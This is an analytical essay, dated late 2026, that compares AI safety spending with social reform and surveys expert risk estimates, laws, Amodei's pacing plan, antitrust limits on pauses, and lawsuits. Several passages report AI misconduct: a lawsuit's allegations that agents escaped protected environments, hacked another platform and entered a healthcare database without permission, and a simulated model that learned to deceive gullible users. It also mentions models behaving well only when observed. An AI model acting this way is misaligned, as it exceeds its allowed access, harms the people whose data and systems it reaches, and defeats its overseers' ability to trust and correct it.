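For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming nobody took extra precautions and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

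| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no extra precautions | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapon design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing | 16.6% | 7% |

When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 per cent the centralisation of power and 22.1 per cent disinformation. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth place with the loss of a shared sense of reality. The panel's worries therefore span the work of both safety researchers and social reformers. Saeri and colleagues argue that dangers arising from market structure need competition policy and labour protections, and that technical safeguards cannot resolve them.

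A "catastrophe" in this study can be much smaller than extinction. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would more than $100 billion in financial losses or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A million people are one in 8,000 of humanity, and $100 billion is about a third of one per cent of annual American economic output. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. Using 21.5 per cent as the risk of extinction in the worked example would be a serious mistake.

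The panel may also be unusually worried. Some members nominated themselves, only a fifth of the invitees the researchers could track completed the survey, and experts rated the dangers they specialise in. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to rate extreme events as more likely than experienced forecasters do. They cite a forecasting tournament that put the risk of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. That was the median among the tournament's AI experts, while its superforecasters, people with very good records of prediction, gave 0.38 per cent. The tournament took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

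In the worked example, safety work beats reform at either of those probabilities if $100 million cuts the risk by a thousandth, and loses at both if it cuts the risk by a hundred-thousandth. The Delphi study doesn't help to choose between these assumptions, because its experts were not asked what would reduce each risk or at what cost. They did expect precautions to cut the chance of catastrophe by roughly two-fifths for both dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power, so they apparently considered neither hopeless.

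### The case for reform first

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan objected to this style of calculation in a 2015 *London Review of Books* review of a book by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. She argued that effective altruists ask what one person's donation can do within existing institutions and leave alone the institutions that produce much of the misery, such as the rules of trade and finance. Nobody knows how to calculate the value of transforming those institutions, so the method tends to leave this out. The political scientist Emily Clough added that good private services can draw people away from public ones, weakening the pressure on governments to improve them. Donors who pay for safety tests might similarly relieve AI companies of a cost.

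Defenders of the method, such as the philosopher Brian Berkey, reply that it does not exclude political change. A campaign with a 1 per cent chance of winning a reform that would save three million lives saves 30,000 lives in expectation, more than the certain reform in the example. This answers the objection in principle, though in practice people may still prefer what they can count. That bias should also hurt AI safety, since nobody can measure how much a grant reduces the risk of extinction. A donor who accepts a guess about AI has no good reason to reject an equally careful guess about a political campaign.

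The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust both guesses. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that probabilities of AI catastrophe "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI risk have no record of similar events and no precise model. They add that even the direction of a policy's effect is uncertain. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might make a disaster more likely, because one flaw in a widely used model would affect everyone who relied on it. In the worked example, safety spending would then have a negative effect.

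Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which means acting before a disaster to help society absorb shocks and limit the damage. They would protect the free press and fair labour markets, build technical expertise in government, and set up early warning systems and whistleblower protections. They argue that these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be like. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience matters for diffuse social harms too. A donor who can't estimate the risk of extinction even to within a factor of a hundred has a reason to favour policies whose value doesn't depend on that risk.

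Resilience works best if society has time to adapt, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it will. They say that turning better AI methods into products takes longer than inventing them, and that organisations take longer still to change how they work. Factories got little benefit from electricity until nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the staff. In August 2024, a survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but the technology accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

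Much of the evidence from 2026 still fits this account. For example, AI has not replaced workers on a mass scale. But some changes have taken only months, such as slower hiring at companies exposed to AI agents and the jump in disclosed software flaws.

The change in AI research itself fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument worst. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that their argument allows for arbitrarily fast progress in methods, since they expect AI to do good and harm mainly when people deploy it. However, a company that uses its own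 agents to build the next model is already deploying them, and it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. Their premise still looks sound for most of the economy, but it offers little reassurance about a danger that begins inside an AI laboratory.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that a gradual start doesn't mean AI will remain like earlier technologies, but accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right anyway. A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that their arguments don't apply to laws on harms AI is already causing, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. A legislator can therefore support such laws without settling how fast AI will change.

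### The case for safety first

Most people who want to put safety first think there is very little time. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

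Broad reform rarely moves that fast. American officials recently revised the form that companies file before a large merger, and the FTC says this took a three-year bipartisan effort. At that pace, a reform started now would take effect at the end of 2029.

The same group's forecasts have changed a lot. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's AI 2027 scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Most of the changes during 2026 were towards earlier dates, and they followed new evidence. But forecasts that can move by more than a year within a few months are a weak basis for spending all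 of one's money on the assumption of a 2027 date.

Other people expect a longer wait. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for AI to exceed human performance was 2061, and 2047 in a 2023 round. Field also surveyed 111 experts, 42 per cent of whom agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. All these answers predate METR's estimate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to that estimate. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while others remain sceptical.

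If the early forecasts are right, safety work is more urgent but also harder to buy. BlueDot Impact, for example, pays people to switch careers to AI safety. Someone who starts retraining now might have barely begun useful research when AI overtakes human researchers. A donor who expects that to happen in 2027 should look for work that produces results within months, such as better security at the laboratories, and should expect less from the next $100 million.

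The shortage of specialists is also a reason both for and against giving the next dollar to AI safety. Field found that 63 per cent of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the basic AI safety idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts knew least about such ideas, though perhaps they hadn't studied them because they already thought the danger wasn't real. When few people understand a problem, each extra specialist may be very valuable. But money can't produce specialists immediately, and Coefficient Giving is already advertising for people to found new safety organisations.

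The argument from irreversibility depends less on dates. A postponed reform can still pass later, but nobody can recover from extinction. This is a strong reason to spend more on safety than a simple count of deaths would suggest, though it is limited because the deaths that occur while a reform waits are also permanent. Some social changes may also be hard to reverse, for instance if AI lets a government rule without its citizens' cooperation.

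### Beliefs that change the answer

A donor might put the risk of extinction at 3 per cent and think that $100 million would cut that risk by a ten-thousandth. Under the worked example's assumptions, safety work would then save 24,000 expected lives and reform 20,000, so the two are nearly tied. The table shows what happens if the donor changes one belief at a time.

| New belief | Lives from safety work | Lives from reform |
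|---|---|---|
| The risk of extinction is 1%, not 3% | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Other funders already support the best safety projects, so the next grant does half as much | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| The reform will last, and save as many lives again in each of the following two decades | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| There is an even chance that powerful AI will arrive first and make the reform useless | 24,000 | 10,000 |
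| Preventing extinction also protects future people, nine for each person now alive | 240,000 | 20,000 |

Counting future people has the largest effect, and some philosophers would count far more than nine for each person alive. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that reasonable people reject this way of valuing extinction, and that sums involving infinite values lead to absurd conclusions. A private donor may rely on this view, but a government that restricts freedom needs reasons that more of its citizens can accept.

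Beliefs about AI itself tend to change together. Field found that experts who thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI were more likely to see AI as a tool without goals and to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Good evidence that a capable model had resisted correction outside a test could change several of their beliefs at once. Someone with the opposite beliefs should worry less if highly capable agents kept accepting correction for years, including when they had a real opportunity to avoid it.

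A donor's view of where AI risk comes from does not settle where the next dollar should go, because someone who holds the novelty view may still doubt that safety research works. Social reform can also reduce AI risk. The donor in the near-tie would switch to a reform that saved 20,000 lives and also cut the risk of extinction by as little as one fifty-thousandth, because that cut would save another 4,800.

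## Which policies serve both aims, and where do they conflict?

Some recent laws may serve both aims because they produce information useful against ordinary harms and loss of control. Other measures reduce one danger but increase the other. Breaking up a dominant AI company, for example, might lower prices but also add a competitor to the race to build more capable systems.

The table shows the main laws, and one important bill, as they stood in early December 2026.

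| Law | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Makers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days |
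| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots must respond to talk of suicide and remind children to take breaks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Great American AI Act | Bill in Congress | Safety rules for the most capable models, combined with limits on state AI laws |

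The bill came out of months of negotiation between a Republican and a Democrat, according to LawAI.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

In November 2026 four nonprofits sued five AI companies. Their court filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), describes several incidents that would interest both camps. It alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform, and that OpenAI found out only days later. It also alleges that an agent got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission. A privacy regulator could learn from a good report on that incident whose medical records the agent could see, and a safety researcher could learn from the same report why the agent went beyond its task.

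The state laws might not produce that report. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the healthcare case might not qualify. In both states, the reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't watch its agents may have little to report. A broader definition and a duty to monitor agents would help with both kinds of harm, but would also create more paperwork.

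Whistleblower protection has a similar gap. SB 53 specifically protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Frances Haugen disclosed what an engagement algorithm did to Facebook's users, and someone in her position at an AI company would have to rely on other laws. Extending the protection to anyone who reports serious harm would not weaken it for safety staff. The main risk is that technical secrets leak to rivals, and legislators can reduce that risk by letting staff report confidentially to a regulator.

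### Liability and manipulative design

The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that making companies pay for the harm they cause has an advantage over requiring audits. (The columnist, Erick Erickson, says Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it.) An audit costs a small company about as much as a big one, whereas liability rises with the harm a product causes. A $5 million audit would take 10% of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million, but only 0.01% for a company that earns $50 billion.

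Liability works less well for the largest harms. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can't pay out more than it has, and no lawsuit would be possible after human extinction. As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Companies would then face damages they could still pay, which would give them a reason to prevent a catastrophe.

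Limits on manipulative design mainly protect users, but they may also help keep AI under control. Since February 2025 the EU has prohibited AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a model trained on users' approval learned to deceive the gullible ones. A developer that has to prove its chatbot doesn't do this would need to measure deception, and it could use the same tests to check whether a model misleads its evaluators. However, rules for public chatbots don't cover an agent that a company uses only for its own research.

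### Amodei's plan

That gap matters to Dario Amodei, who proposed federal legislation on 30 November 2026 that would also cover models a company hasn't released. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants it to go more slowly. His plan has five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

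- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model (one of the most capable) or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block its release, its internal use or further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
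- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making companies wait before they use a new model to help build the next.
- Further rules would moderate how fast the whole industry advances.

States could still pass stricter laws in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The bill in Congress takes a different approach.

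Anthropic has started its own 14-day waiting period, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) sees the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's promise is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months under Amodei's recommendation. The real delay would be shorter, because a company could keep using its older models for research while it waited.

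Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security problems in its systems. Better security clearly serves both aims, since it can protect customers' data as well as the models.

The tests in Amodei's plan would do little about advertising, price-fixing or lost jobs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed separate remedies for economic disruption, including wage insurance and a larger social safety net. But Congress could easily pass the safety rules without funding the help for displaced workers.

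Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society warned about this kind of outcome in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Tech Policy Press, 2023), which draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from "lawless violence" by white mobs. Murakawa argues that reformers then focused on making police follow proper procedures, which made the police's own violence harder to challenge and helped fill America's prisons. Chen fears that AI campaigners will likewise end up enforcing routine audits and risk assessments while companies keep profiting from surveillance and weak labour protection.

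The warning applies best to the first three parts of Amodei's plan, because a company could pass every test without changing how it makes money. It applies less well to the speed limit, since a 90-day wait could cost a company a lot. Chen also doesn't show that audits prevent deeper reform. An audit that also examined how a company's products monitor workers would give trade unions evidence they rarely have now.

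### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would get rules that suit them. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his main reason: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He says the plan would not work at all for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

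Legislators can meet much of this objection by exempting small developers. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. But a small model can also be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. As training methods improve, models below a fixed limit will become more capable. An exemption therefore protects competition but leaves some risks unchecked, and legislators would have to keep revising the limit.

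Sacks also disputes that METR, which has evaluators inside Anthropic, is independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Critics of the industry who reject his politics could share this worry. A public agency could assign evaluators to companies and pay the evaluators from a levy on the industry, so that no company chose its own. The rules might reduce the danger even if Anthropic profited from them. The useful test is whether they would be worth having if start-ups got help with the cost.

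### When competitors agree to slow down

Companies that fear being overtaken could agree to slow down together, but they might then break the law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it. Engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. How much legal risk a pause carries depends on its design:

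| Design | Antitrust risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Low | Small, since rivals can continue |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain | Larger, if the companies obey |
| The companies make a formal agreement with checks and penalties | High | Largest |
| A statute orders companies to stop at a defined danger level | Very low | Large, if the government enforces it |

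The features that would make a private pause work, such as commitments and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow down. All four are also defendants in the nonprofits' lawsuit, which seeks to make them stop.

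AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, and people with very different politics oppose it. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, but also opposes a general exemption.

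A cartel normally makes money by restricting supply while nobody else can fill the gap. A slowdown that bound only the leading AI companies would let others catch up, which a cartel would not normally want. But if the leaders also obtained rules that kept newcomers out, they could keep their customers and spend less on new models. Critics therefore have most reason to object to a private agreement combined with barriers to entry. A waiting period that Congress set for every frontier developer would avoid much of the problem, because the companies would not have to negotiate with one another.

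### Sanders and Schneier's reforms

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier propose reforms to the economy around AI. They want companies to pay for the energy and environmental damage that AI causes, and governments to tax and redistribute the profits. They also want strong antitrust enforcement and a legal duty for companies to consider people besides their majority shareholders.

| Reform | Effect on existing harms | Effect on loss of control |
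|---|---|---|
| Companies pay energy and environmental costs | Neighbours and other electricity customers pay less | Might slow the growth of computing slightly |
| Tax and redistribution | Supports people who lose work | Buys no safety by itself, and could make governments rely on AI profits |
| Antitrust enforcement | Limits prices and political power | Could add competitors to the race |
| Wider duties for directors | Makes it easier to put the public before profit | Makes it easier to delay a risky model |

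The first effect on control is probably small. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of running a model, and a new charge doubles the price of electricity. The running cost would rise by 10 per cent. If it then fell at the rate Roodman and Bye measured for prices, 13-fold a year, it would return to its original level in about two weeks.

Requiring directors to consider more than shareholders' interests also seems less effective in practice than in theory. Directors of Anthropic and OpenAI's main company already have such duties because both are public benefit corporations, yet both companies are still racing to build more powerful AI. Usually only shareholders can enforce these duties, so a stronger version would let employees or a public official sue as well.

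Schneier and Sanders reject pauses in research, bans on new data centres and federal screening of frontier models because they think these measures neglect the social problems behind AI. They add that China's success with open-weight models shows that secrecy or a pledge to cut back would be futile. That is a strong argument against trying to withhold abilities that open-weight models already have, but a weaker one against delaying the most capable models, because the best open-weight models still trail them by some months.

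None of the four reforms would show whether a model misleads its testers. Schneier and Sanders observe that developers fixed the technical faults they prioritised but left others, such as flattery, which pleases users. If developers neglect faults that don't hurt sales, they may also neglect a fault that no customer would notice, such as a model's tendency to behave well only when observed. Schneier and Sanders's account of incentives is therefore a reason for the compulsory testing they oppose.

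### Open models and public computers

Their best example of an alternative is Apertus, which two Swiss universities and a national computing centre released in September 2025. Its developers published the trained model and described how they made it, so outsiders can study it. Because Apertus is much less capable than the leading models, it adds little to the danger of losing control of AI, but it also does little to check the leading companies' market power.

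This conflict would grow if Apertus became more capable. A free public model that matched the leaders would be an excellent check on monopoly, but nobody could withdraw it if it turned out to be dangerous. Building it would also add another developer to the race. One compromise is to publish a model only after outsiders have tested it and the most capable systems have moved well ahead. The leading companies would keep their advantage during the delay, but competitors and researchers would eventually get the model.

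Public computing raises the same problem in a milder form. Under SB 53, California also began planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute. Such a cluster can serve both aims if universities use it to study how models behave or to build small models for hospitals and schools. But a government that uses it to try to catch up with the leading companies becomes another competitor.

Public ownership of existing AI companies would avoid adding another company. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own 50 per cent of AI companies (Fortune, 2026). But the government would then profit from the same products it had to regulate.

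### Giving the government more power

Amodei's plan would let the US government block a model, and in 2026 the same government punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance. An official who can delay a release worth billions of dollars could hint that approval would come faster if the company dropped such a refusal. Evaluators with employee-level access might also see customers' conversations, which police and intelligence agencies would find useful.

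Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to govern the power to block models, so that decisions are not arbitrary or secret. Civil liberties groups would probably want more. Congress could give the power to an agency separate from the military and the police, let companies appeal to a court, and prohibit evaluators from passing on personal data. These protections would reduce safety very little, because a tester can check whether a model can design a virus without knowing who the model's users are.

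### The alliances of late 2026

The nonprofits' lawsuit brings together groups that usually work on different problems: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the online child-safety group Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which normally deals with things like false advertising, and ask a San Francisco judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Their main evidence is what the companies' own leaders have said about the dangers. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

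The plaintiffs face a difficult case because this law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A victory would bind only the defendants, and it would not by itself change the chatbots and feeds people already use. The suit could also discourage executives from speaking frankly about risk if a court can use what they say to stop their work, which is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory.

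Voters have had more success with local measures against data centres. On 3 November 2026 they sided against the industry in nearly all of the 41 measures CNBC counted in 10 states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* says the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution. Their votes may also slow the growth of computing power, which some safety campaigners want for different reasons. But neither group gains much if a company builds in another town or country instead, perhaps one with dirtier electricity and weaker oversight.

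On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited the commitments to pause that Anthropic had dropped in February. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. They included Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute behind the 2023 pause letter, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long argued that fears of an AI takeover are misguided. The signatures are weak evidence of support for any particular law, because people who agree that a company's conduct contradicts its warnings can still disagree about whether to change the conduct or ignore the warnings.

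These alliances will soon face a harder test in Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton that there may be hope for both a national privacy law and rules on AI risk. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so supporters of either kind of law would need Republican votes.
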